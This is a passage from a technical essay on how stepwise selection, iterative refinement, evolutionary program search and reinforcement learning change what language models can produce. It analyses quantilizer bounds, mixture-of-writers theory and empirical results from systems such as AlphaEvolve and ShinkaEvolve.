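The same multiplication weakens the quantilizer's guarantee. When a quantilizer makes a single choice from the top fraction q, it makes any action at most 1/q times as likely. If it makes T choices in a row, it can make a sequence of actions up to 1/qᵀ times as likely, and the expected harm can grow by the same factor. With q = 0.01, the limit is a factor of 100 for one choice, 10,000 for two and a million for three. After 100 choices it is 10²⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful in practice.

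A simple case reaches the limit exactly. Suppose human traders sell a stock on 10% of days, each day's choice is independent, and ten days of selling in a row would cause a crash. Under the human distribution, this happens in one of every 10 billion ten-day periods on average. Now suppose a 0.1-quantilizer chooses separately each day, with a utility function that always ranks selling first. The top tenth of the distribution consists entirely of selling, so the agent sells every day and the crash is certain, even though a human trader might well have made the same choice on any one of those days.

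If the quantilizer chose once among complete ten-day plans, the chance of a crash would be at most ten times the human rate, or one in a billion. Carey applies the theory to multi-step tasks this way, treating an "action" in the theorem as a policy for the whole task. Choosing a 99th-percentile action a hundred times produces a policy far beyond the 99th percentile. The trusted distribution would produce a run in which all hundred decisions were among the best 1% for their situations about once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts.

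Choosing among complete plans keeps the guarantee but limits what the agent can achieve. A 0.01-quantilizer over complete plans does about as well as the best 1% of the trusted runs. That may be enough for stacking blocks, but if the task is to cure cancer and almost none of the trusted runs end in a cure, the limit that keeps disasters rare will keep cures rare too. An agent that quantilizes each action separately might find the cure, but it loses the original guarantee. Moderate choices at each step might have some other safety benefit, but the quantilizer theorem does not establish one.

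The same bound holds under repeated choice if the total cost is the sum of separate costs for each action and no action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one. The expected total is then still at most 1/q times the trusted distribution's total. A trader who risks a small clerical error on each sale is in this position. The 1/q factor compounds when the cost depends on a combination of actions, as in the crash, or when earlier actions change what later ones can do.

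### When the choices don't add up

Stepwise selection often moves a policy less than the limits nᵀ and T × (log n − (n − 1)/n) allow. In the coin example with two candidates per bit, the limit on the probability ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but the all-ones sequence, which gains the most, becomes only 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, times as likely. The KL divergence is 13.1 nats, compared with a limit of 19.3. Both fall short because the two candidates are the same half of the time, which leaves nothing to choose. Language models also have many steps where the candidates are the same, since their branching factor can be close to one.

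An output can also remain very rare after a large increase in its probability. Even with best-of-2 at each bit, the all-ones sequence appears in only about one in 3 trillion runs. It becomes common only when each step has enough candidates to make a 1 nearly certain, as it does with ten per bit.

The choices also have to push in a consistent direction. If the evaluator picked between the two bits at random, the finished sequences would follow the base distribution exactly, however many choices it made. If it favoured ones in odd positions and zeros in even positions, the divergence would again be 13.1 nats, but the sequences would still average 50 ones, and those with 75 ones would be even rarer than under the base policy. Similarly, an evaluator that favours shorter text in one round and more detail in the next may leave the text close to where it started, even after many rounds.

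Some tasks give no useful signal until the end. Suppose the 100 bits are a password and the evaluator can only report whether a complete sequence is correct. Every unfinished sequence gets the same score, so choosing bit by bit is no better than guessing. An exact score for each unfinished sequence would let the search find the password in at most 100 steps, but computing that score would require already knowing the password.

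## Does putting earlier attempts into the prompt widen what a model can produce?

Iterative refinement puts earlier attempts into the prompt, which changes the distribution the next attempt comes from, so the rule that n samples make any output at most n times as likely doesn't apply.

How far refinement can move a model then depends on how the model uses the earlier attempts in its prompt. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple case where the model can infer only what kind of writer produced those attempts.

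### A model as a mixture of writers

Suppose many writers produced the training data, each with their own policy for answering a prompt. Every training document consists of a prompt and several answers by the same writer, who wrote each answer independently of the others. A model that has learned this data perfectly predicts the next answer by weighting the writers:

P(answer | prompt, history) = Σ P(writer | history) × P(answer | prompt, writer)

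With no history, a writer's weight is their share of the training data. Each answer in the history multiplies that weight by the probability that the writer would have given that answer, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one.

Yu and colleagues' algorithm uses this by controlling which earlier attempts the prompt includes. The model writes an attempt, an evaluator scores it, and the software adds the attempt to the prompt only if its score reaches a threshold. The model then writes the next attempt from the resulting prompt. After n attempts, the software returns the highest-scoring one.

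For a small example, take the program that merges meetings, and suppose that experts wrote 5% of the training data and novices 95%.

| Writer | Excellent program | Decent program | Poor program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Novice | 0% | 4% | 96% |

Suppose also that a program's grade is the only evidence of whether an expert or a novice wrote it. With the original prompt, the model writes an excellent program 5% × 10% = 0.5% of the time, or once in 200 attempts. An expert is ten times as likely as a novice to write a decent program, so including one decent program in the prompt raises the odds that the writer is an expert from 1:19 to 10:19.

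| Decent programs in the prompt | Weight on experts | Chance that the next program is excellent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 34% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 84% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 98% | 9.8% |

If the threshold lets decent programs through, the algorithm finds an excellent one after about 29 attempts on average, compared with 200 for independent sampling.

The trick works because the training data contain no scores. About two thirds of the decent programs the model writes from the original prompt reflect its novice side. But when the prompt contains three decent programs in a row, the model treats them as one writer's typical work, because the prompt doesn't show that the software discarded the poor ones.

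Putting every attempt into the prompt, without the filter, gives no gain. Each new attempt is still excellent 0.5% of the time on average, but the successes are concentrated in a few runs. If the first three programs are poor, the chance that the fourth is excellent falls to 0.07%. Over a long run the model settles into imitating one kind of writer, and 95% of the time that is the novice. A run of 200 unfiltered attempts therefore contains an excellent program only about 5% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-200.

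### A ceiling that no prompt can raise

In the example, the chance of an excellent program approaches 10% but never exceeds it. The model's distribution is always a weighted average of the writers' distributions, so no prompt can make an answer more likely than it is for the writer most likely to give it.

The theorem that separates parallel from sequential methods rests on this fact. Take a task with a single best answer, and ask how many samples a method needs to get within a small error ε of always returning it. For any parallel method, there are cases where it needs at least

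M = (1 − ε) / (probability of the best answer under the base policy).

For sequential methods, the corresponding minimum is

M* = (1 − ε) / (probability of the best answer under the best single writer).

These are about 200 and 10 in the example. M* is smaller than M whenever the writers differ in how often they give the best answer.

A low minimum doesn't guarantee that any method gets near it, so Yu and colleagues also bound the cost of their own algorithm, in a version that samples from the original prompt until it has collected enough good attempts to identify the writer. Call the number of samples this takes B. If M is below B, the algorithm needs about as many samples as best-of-n. Otherwise it needs, up to logarithmic factors,

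M* + √(B × (M − M*)).

Filtering therefore helps only on problems that are hard for the base policy. The bound also requires every answer above the threshold to be clearly more likely to come from the best writer than from any other. If the evaluator instead gives higher scores to a confident bluffer's answers, the same filter makes the model more likely to bluff.

This ceiling supports the view that the risks of search stay bounded because, unlike the limit for stepwise selection, it doesn't grow with the number of steps. Changing the prompt can raise an output's probability by a factor of at most one over the writer's share of the data, which is 20 in the example. Further rounds add more attempts but don't multiply that factor. The probability that n rounds of refinement produce a particular harmful program is therefore at most n times the probability that the writer most inclined to write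 it would do so in one attempt.

### Testing the filter

Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on five sets of questions: MATH500 (500 competition-style maths problems), GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), and three smaller sets from American maths competitions (40, 30 and 30 problems). They used two small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the evaluator. The prompt included at most the three most recent accepted attempts.

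Filtered history beat best-of-n for both models, even when all methods got the same computing time. On MATH500 and one of the 30-problem sets, its lead held or grew with more attempts. On the other three sets, the other methods gradually caught up. One answer in a set of 30 problems changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, so the MATH500 result is more informative.

On MATH500, thresholds of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97 gave nearly the same accuracy, while 0.90 and 0.99 did worse. With 128 attempts and a threshold of 0.97, 383 of the 500 problems ended with three accepted attempts in the prompt. Another 26 ended with none, so on those problems the algorithm was just best-of-n. Keeping the three highest-scoring attempts whether or not they meet the threshold would avoid empty prompts, but all three may be wrong on a hard problem, and this method gave lower accuracy, especially with few attempts.

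Putting unfiltered earlier attempts into the prompt did substantially better than best-of-n on the two hardest levels of MATH500, which doesn't fit the theory's prediction of no gain on average. On the easier problems, it did slightly worse. *The Sequential Edge* also found that, with equal token budgets, chains of attempts that build on earlier ones beat voting among independent answers in 95.6% of the configurations it tested, across five open models and three benchmarks.

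The instructions may explain part of the gain. In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues warned the model that the earlier solutions might contain errors and asked it to criticise them before starting again. That task is very different from continuing in the same writer's style. When they removed the request for criticism in a separate test on MATH500, filtered history still did better, so the filter itself contributes something.

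### How real models could break the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the assumption that an earlier attempt carries no information about the problem itself, but real attempts often do. A failed proof can contain a correct lemma, and an error message can point to the faulty line.

Suppose a proof needs a lemma that even the best writer finds once in 100 attempts, and a final step that the same writer, given the lemma, also finds once in 100 attempts. From scratch, that writer completes the proof once in 10,000 attempts. With the lemma in the prompt, the chance rises to one in 100, far above the supposed ceiling of one in 10,000. If an evaluator can recognise the lemma, the whole search takes about 200 attempts. Each further lemma adds about 100 attempts to the search but makes the proof 100 times rarer from scratch, so the gains multiply, as they do in stepwise selection. The success of unfiltered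 history on hard problems suggests that models learn more from earlier attempts than just who wrote them.

Even if the assumption held, the ceiling could be too high to matter. A writer who supplied a millionth of the training data allows a million-fold increase. If every document is treated as the work of a separate writer, one of them produces the *Alice in Wonderland* passage with certainty, so the ceiling for that text is 100%. Nobody has a list of the writers behind a model trained on much of the web, or knows how often each would produce harmful output. Developers also train models further after this stage, often with reinforcement learning, and the result may not be a mixture of the original writers.

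In the theory, each answer also comes from a single writer. In a two-part task, one writer might get the first part right 90% of the time and the second part 1% of the time, while another has the reverse success rates. Either writer alone would complete the task 0.9% of the time. Combining the first writer's first part with the second writer's second part would succeed 81% of the time, provided the two parts fit together.

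### Splicing attempts together

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, built a search that joins parts of different attempts. Besides extending an attempt in the usual way, the software can

- follow the beginning of one attempt with the latter part of another (crossover),
- replace one step with a step from another attempt (translocation),
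- append everything that is distinctive in one attempt to another (combination), or
- delete a step.

Where cutting and pasting makes no sense, as with computer programs, the software asks the model to do the merging.

In one case, the question was which record label the singer of the album *Back to Bedlam* belonged to. One attempt answered Atlantic Records. Another found both Atlantic and Custard Records but also answered wrongly. The software moved a reasoning step from the second attempt into the first, and the resulting attempt correctly answered Custard Records.

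Xu and colleagues offer an intuition, which they say is not a formal theory, for why splicing can find what ordinary sampling misses. It uses a text's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. Over a long text, unusually surprising and unusually predictable tokens tend to balance out, so most samples fall in a band of typical probability, with total surprisal close to the average.

The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that the model's uncertainty about the next token, given all the text so far, never exceeds κ nats. For a text of T tokens and any margin ε above κ, the chance that an ordinary sample's surprisal lies more than ε × T from the average therefore shrinks exponentially with T. The second is that each token carries at least ρ nats of information about the next one. When pieces of independent samples are joined, the token before each join carries no information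 about the token after it, so m joins raise the expected surprisal by at least m × ρ. Once this increase exceeds ε × T + log 2, some of the spliced texts must have a surprisal more than ε × T from the ordinary average.

These conditions are demanding. The number of joins has to grow with the length of the text, so a single splice in a long answer is not guaranteed to escape the band. And since m is smaller than T while ε is larger than κ, ρ has to exceed κ, which means one token would have to carry more information about its neighbour than the model's greatest uncertainty about any token given the whole text. The band is also wider than it sounds. The average surprisal per token is at most about κ, so for long texts the lower edge falls below zero and only the upper edge excludes anything.

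The band also doesn't mark the limit of what search can reach, because the proof of confinement covers ordinary samples, not samples that an evaluator has selected step by step. In the example of 100 fair coin flips, every sequence has the same probability, so the sequence of 100 ones lies exactly in the middle of the band, but only stepwise selection has a realistic chance of producing it.

Leaving the band also doesn't show that an output is good. Suppose a model calls the unknown in an equation x or y with equal probability, then sticks to its choice 99% of the time. Splicing the first half of one solution to the second half of another raises the average surprisal by about 2.3 nats, entirely because some of the spliced solutions introduce one letter and solve for the other.

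Xu and colleagues checked the prediction on 4,000 samples from the small model Llama 3.2 3B on maths problems. They defined the band as the 10th to 90th percentile of surprisal per token, which was 0.079 to 0.301 nats. Of 1,000 further continuations sampled in the usual way, 10.2% landed above the band, close to the 10% that the definition implies. The share was 33.0% for direct splices and 27.3% when the model rewrote a continuation to include a piece of another attempt.

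The rewrites are the more telling result because the model wrote them itself. When the prompt included part of another attempt, the model produced text that was unusually surprising given the original prompt much more often. But the test measured only surprisal, not how many of the surprising answers were right. In this system, an evaluator picks out the useful answers by scoring each attempt on a list of smaller goals. When Xu and colleagues removed that scoring in an experiment with logic puzzles, the benefit of the search disappeared.

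### One long search or many short ones

A model can also build on failed attempts within a single response. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so they can draw on earlier dead ends when writing later steps. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) constructs a puzzle where one long chain does as well as exponentially many short ones.

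The puzzle is a map with two separate, identical halves. The model gets a starting point in one half and a possible destination at the far end of each half, and has to say which destination connects to the starting point. The route passes through a series of junctions. A short path and a long path connect each junction to the next, and each junction also has a dead end. The model sees the map only as a shuffled list of connections between randomly numbered points, so it can't easily tell from a junction where each path leads.

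They trained one group of small models from scratch on worked solutions that listed only the shortest route, a second on direct but not necessarily shortest routes, and a third on complete searches, including the wrong turns. On maps of depth five, the models trained on complete searches always found a valid route. Those trained on direct routes succeeded 11.16% of the time, and those trained on shortest routes succeeded 0.0% of the time.

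The models trained on shortest routes were in effect guessing at every junction. There are three ways to go at the first and four unexplored ones at each later junction, so for a map of depth d the chance of guessing the shortest route is

1 / (3 × 4ᵈ⁻¹).

At depth five, a single attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 768, so about 530 independent attempts give an even chance of success. At depth ten, an even chance takes about 545,000 attempts. A complete search visits each point at most once, so its length grows only in proportion to the depth.

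That comparison is between models trained differently, but the pattern also held within one model. When Mirtaheri and colleagues cut off the complete searches at various lengths, extending a chain, up to a point, helped more than drawing exponentially many extra samples. For the same total number of tokens, longer chains always did better.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also prove a version of the result for maps without dead ends, where the long path is twice the length of the short one. On a map of depth 1,000, a chain that can explore 2.2 times the length of the shortest route can succeed at least 99% of the time. Chains limited to 1.35 times that length are right at most 50.06% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and a majority vote among them would need about 150,000 chains to reach the right answer two times out of three. The proof assumes that a chain can look up only the neighbours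 of points it has already reached. The paper gives reasons to think that language models work roughly like this on such maps, but doesn't prove it.

Three larger open models, each with about 32 billion parameters, showed the same trend on a small map. They did no better than chance without a chain of thought. Their accuracy rose only after roughly a thousand tokens, and extra samples helped only after that point.

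Each of these long searches is a single ordinary sample from its policy, with no evaluator picking anything along the way. A route that turns up once in 768 short attempts can be the normal result of one long attempt. So a claim about what a model produces "in one attempt" means little without a stated limit on the attempt's length.

Longer chains are not always better. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared chains that the same model wrote for the same question. On maths benchmarks, picking the shortest chain raised accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over picking one at random, depending on the model. Picking the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the benchmarks. The two findings are compatible because a chain that is too short for the necessary search will fail, but when a model is free to choose the length,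 an unusually long chain may mean that it stopped making progress.

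## Does sequential search find results that repeated sampling misses?

To learn whether building on earlier attempts helps with problems that people actually want solved, researchers have to compare sequential search with repeated sampling on those problems, rather than on puzzles built for an experiment. They also have to give both methods the same money, time or number of attempts. Most such comparisons concern evolutionary program search, a form of iterative refinement that draws on a collection of earlier programs instead of a single chain.

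### How a program evolves

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. The user supplies a rough first program and an evaluation function, which runs any candidate and returns a score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The software picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It shows them to a language model with their scores and asks for changes to the parent.
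3. It applies the changes, runs the new program and scores it.
4. It adds the result to the database, where later rounds can draw on it.

The database favours high scores but also keeps programs that work in different ways, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else.

In mathematics, the evolved program is usually itself a search procedure. It has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to try to improve the best construction found so far. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems this way in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. They note that one slow call to the language model can start a low-compute search through millions of candidates.

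On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method had needed 49 since 1969. AlphaEvolve made 15 rounds of changes to produce the program that found the new method. These successes show that a long search can reach new results, but they don't show that repeated sampling would have missed them.

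ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system that works in much the same way. It also rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones and divides its requests among several language models.

### Switching evolution off

Novikov and colleagues tested how much evolution contributes to the system's results. They compared the full system with a version that gave the language model the same starting program every time, so that nothing it wrote could influence later attempts. With the same amount of computation, the full system did better on both tasks, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem (how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping). Removing other parts, including the background information in the prompt and the larger of the two language models, also worsened the results.

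In *CodeEvolve*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of their open-source system with Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters. One task was to pack 32 circles into a square so as to maximize the sum of their radii. Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. A simpler version of evolution and repeated prompting with the starting program both fell short.

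They also varied which earlier programs the model saw. Versions that showed it good programs from elsewhere in the population could beat AlphaEvolve's packing, but versions that showed it only the parent's ancestors could not. Combining ideas from separate attempts therefore helped more than building on a single line of attempts.

Both controls allow the model only one round of edits to a starting program that may be very crude. A developer without an evolutionary system would more likely ask the model many times to write a complete program from scratch. The two tests therefore show that many rounds of editing beat one round, but not that they beat the best use of the same budget without feedback.

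### Nine problems at $20 each

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested repeated sampling more fairly in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Their first baseline, best-of-n, samples complete programs written from scratch and keeps the best one.

The second baseline adds a minimal form of sequential search. It generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score, and puts them and their scores into the prompt for the next 20. After ten rounds it starts over.

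They compared both baselines with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, with the same prompts and very few mathematical hints. Robert Lange, one of ShinkaEvolve's developers, helped run it, and the researchers tuned some of its settings because the defaults weren't competitive.

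Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the simple sequential method did so on six. The table shows five problems that illustrate these mixed results. Higher is better in every row.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Simple sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve, for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
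| Smallest triangle among 11 points | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

The comparison between the two baselines best isolates the effect of searching sequentially, because they share a model and a budget and differ mainly in whether the model sees earlier programs. The sequential method had a slight lead, doing better on four problems, tying on three and doing worse on two, even though its longer prompts made each program more expensive.

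The tally against ShinkaEvolve is less reliable. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. An earlier workshop paper by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reported that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems, compared with four in the later paper.

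Prompts can matter as much as the search method. ShinkaEvolve's own prompt for packing circles includes advice such as placing larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. With that prompt, it found its best packing in all three runs, but with the minimal prompt it did so in only one of three. The same advice made both baselines slightly worse. A comparison between systems that each use their own prompt may therefore mostly measure the effect of the prompts' advice.

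### Who sets the ceiling

On several of the nine problems, all the methods reached the same or nearly the same value. Gideoni and colleagues suspected that the way people had set up these problems limited the results more than the search did. They tested this on the uncertainty inequality, a problem about a function and its Fourier transform in which a lower bound is better.

The usual setup builds the function from four polynomial terms and searches for the best coefficients. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 this way, and all three methods reached the same value for $20. The researchers then allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With this new setup, every method reached 0.3482, also for $20, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

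Narrowing a problem had the opposite effect. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods stopped at a total of 2.514.

Ties like these are weak evidence about harder problems. If a few coefficients describe every permitted answer, any competent program can find nearly the best one, which leaves little for a cleverer search to discover. None of the systems could have found the better bound under the old setup because it required a function outside the set they were searching, and a person had to enlarge that set.

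The most striking exception is the kissing number problem, where AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, while both baselines reached only 438. Gideoni and colleagues leave AlphaEvolve out of their formal comparison because its budget is unknown and probably much larger, and it probably had more domain knowledge. With a $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve found 402 spheres, fewer than independent sampling did, so an evolutionary loop alone isn't enough to match AlphaEvolve's result.

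Still, sequence may matter for this problem. AlphaEvolve passes the best arrangement so far to the next program, which can spend all its time improving it. The simple sequential baseline passes on only the text of earlier programs and their scores. The full system also did better on kissing numbers than the version without evolution at equal budgets, although that version was a weak control. Comparing AlphaEvolve with an independent sampler given the same budget and hints would be a much better test.

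### Long runs with short ancestries

A run of several hundred rounds may combine far fewer useful steps. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four systems including ShinkaEvolve. The path from the starting program to a run's best program typically had only six steps on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. Most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result. About 30% of the lines of code a run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier.

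They also took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and gave a model the same prompt ten more times for each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Much of the gain therefore came from what the prompt already contained, and the rest came from keeping an unusually good sample.

On mathematical problems, a standard optimisation method could often replace the later rounds. The researchers took programs from the middle of a run and used the method to adjust their numerical constants, with just 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. The method still depended on the early rounds, which had produced the programs it adjusted.

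Six steps can still take a search a long way, since the gains from selecting at each step multiply. But a strong model may write an equally good program in one attempt, without retracing those six edits, and that program can then run a long search of its own. Gideoni and colleagues let each program run for up to five minutes. The programs were written independently, but each could try and improve a huge number of candidates before returning one. This may be why repeated sampling did so well on problems where a computer can score a candidate quickly.

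### Famous problems solved in 2026

AI models settled several well-known open problems in 2026. Using these results as evidence for sequential search requires knowing how many attempts failed and what the model saw between attempts.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians generally believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this by finding an infinite family of better arrangements, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI said it used a general-purpose reasoning model, without scaffolding to search through proof strategies.

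That description rules out an evolutionary system like AlphaEvolve, but it fits a single long chain of thought and a proof picked from thousands of independent attempts equally well. We can't tell whether the proof came from one long run or repeated sampling without knowing how many attempts there were and how OpenAI chose among them.

The Jacobian conjecture was that a map with polynomial coordinates has a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant of the map's derivatives is a non-zero constant. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved it in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

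Repeated sampling works well when answers are quick to verify, because a computer can check many candidates. Tao's remark about brute force suggests that blindly enumerating polynomials is unlikely to have produced the counterexample, but a language model doesn't sample blindly. These facts alone don't show whether the counterexample came from one long run, many samples or a staged search, so we can't use it to answer the question either.

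*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a staged search solved the problem. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof from Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro then answered yes to a further question, and Aristotle used that answer to produce a new, computer-checkable proof by 6 January. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the new proof.

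Georgiev and colleagues similarly used three systems in sequence on the finite field Kakeya problem. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Google's Deep Think proved that it works, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer can check.

In both cases, the later stages clearly used the output of the earlier ones. But without a matched control, we can't conclude that independent attempts using the same resources would have failed.

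Famous solutions can also result from selection across problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, mentions a project in which AI screened 700 supposedly open conjectures from a database of Erdős problems before human experts evaluated the results. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 700 problems would solve about seven. Anyone who saw only those seven would greatly overestimate the model's chance of solving a typical open problem, even if it had tried each one only once.

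### Where earlier attempts help

Sequential search helps most clearly when one attempt gives the model information it didn't have before. Gideoni and colleagues also tested their baselines on ten machine learning competitions, with 24 hours for each. The sequential baseline beat independent sampling on seven of the ten and reached at least a silver-medal score on five, compared with three for independent sampling. Even the independent baseline needed some feedback, because small details in the data or the computing environment meant that first drafts almost never ran. The researchers therefore had the model debug each program until it worked.

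Sequence had no such advantage in programming contests that ask for good approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. With 50 programs per problem, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems, and independent sampling had the higher average of the two. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve's strict sequence may commit it to a poor approach early on. (The lower average of the sequential baseline was mostly due to a single problem.)

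*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the value of new information by comparing two versions of the same evolutionary search that differed only in what the model could find out. In one version, an agent could write and run its own experiments before submitting a program, such as generating test cases and measuring where the program did badly. In the other, it could only edit and submit programs.

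On two scheduling and packing tasks, the experimenting version produced better programs on average with all three models tested. The official test cases were hidden, so the agent couldn't practice on them. The experimenting version also needed far fewer official evaluations to match the other version's final quality, but whether it saved money depended on the model and the budget.

Sequential search may help more with code than with competition mathematics. Xu and colleagues compared their splicing search with majority voting among independent answers on three open Qwen3 models, giving both methods the same amount of computation per problem. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the search scored 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points higher, a difference of less than two problems. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, it scored 4.1 to 7.7 points higher.

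The search's lead in programming may come partly from better checking. The model wrote executable checks for the search's smaller goals, and the search used them to choose its final program. Best-of-n with the same checks would have been a fairer comparison than voting. Xu and colleagues' results on open problems have a similar gap, because they compare the search only with other evolutionary systems. Its best packing of 26 circles had a total radius of 2.632, which independent sampling also reached in the $20 experiment with a different model.

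Sequential search also depends on how a task rewards partial success. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score changes smoothly, so that small improvements raise the score and the search can build on them. It sometimes did poorly on other problems.

On one problem with a smooth score, they also varied how many processes searched in parallel while sharing their best constructions. Twenty processes beat the published record much sooner than two did, but needed more language model calls to do so. For the same amount of money, running fewer processes for longer worked better. The results were noisy, and the comparison didn't include fully independent sampling, but they suggest that on such problems a model call helps more when it can start from a better construction.

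## Does training on selected outputs add anything the model could not already sample?

Search at run time does not change a model's weights. A developer can also train the model on the outputs that scored well and then sample from it again, so that the best outputs of one round become ordinary in the next.

### Sample, score, train, repeat

For reasoning models, the usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each training problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. A training step then makes the right answers more likely, and the updated model writes the next batch.

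In a standard version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), each answer in a group gets the weight

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If one of eight answers is right, the right answer gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, all eight answers are wrong more than 99% of the time.

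Suppose that training only reweighted the answers to a prompt, so that after each round the model exactly reproduced the distribution of selected answers. The best of four best-of-4 answers is the best of 16, so ten rounds of best-of-4 would be equivalent to picking the best of about a million samples from the original model. The factor of n compounds with each round, as it does in stepwise selection. With a finite number of samples, though, a right answer that is never sampled can't become more likely, and if answers are marked only right or wrong, selection can't favour partly correct ones that might lead towards it.

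Training on selected outputs reweights the model's answers to a given prompt, but it also changes how the model responds to other problems, so a habit learned on easy problems could make a hard one solvable. Researchers disagree about how much this adds.

### The crossover in pass@k

They usually measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right, averaged over a set of problems. To estimate it for one problem, they draw n samples, with n at least k, count the number c that are right, and compute the chance that a random k of the n include a right one:

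pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

A trained model can do much better than its base model with one attempt per problem (k = 1) and worse with many. Suppose the base model solves each problem on 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves 60% of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the rest. At k = 1, the trained model leads by 54% to 5%. The two are about level at k = 18, and at k = 64 the base model leads by 96% to 60%.

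Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For maths, they compared base models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) to versions trained by reinforcement learning. They ran similar comparisons for programming and for questions about images. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

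They concluded that this kind of training makes the model better at producing solutions it could already find, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. On a 2024 maths competition, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning scored above its base model at every k, so the test can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

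They also found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, so a low value means the text was predictable under the base model. This is weaker evidence, partly because it came from only two problems. An average over tokens can also hide a few decisive ones. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, ten tokens with a base probability of 10% each make the answer 10 billion times rarer than if those tokens were certain, but raise its perplexity by only about 2%.

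### Lucky guesses

A large k also gives a model many chances to guess. Answers in the AIME, which many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

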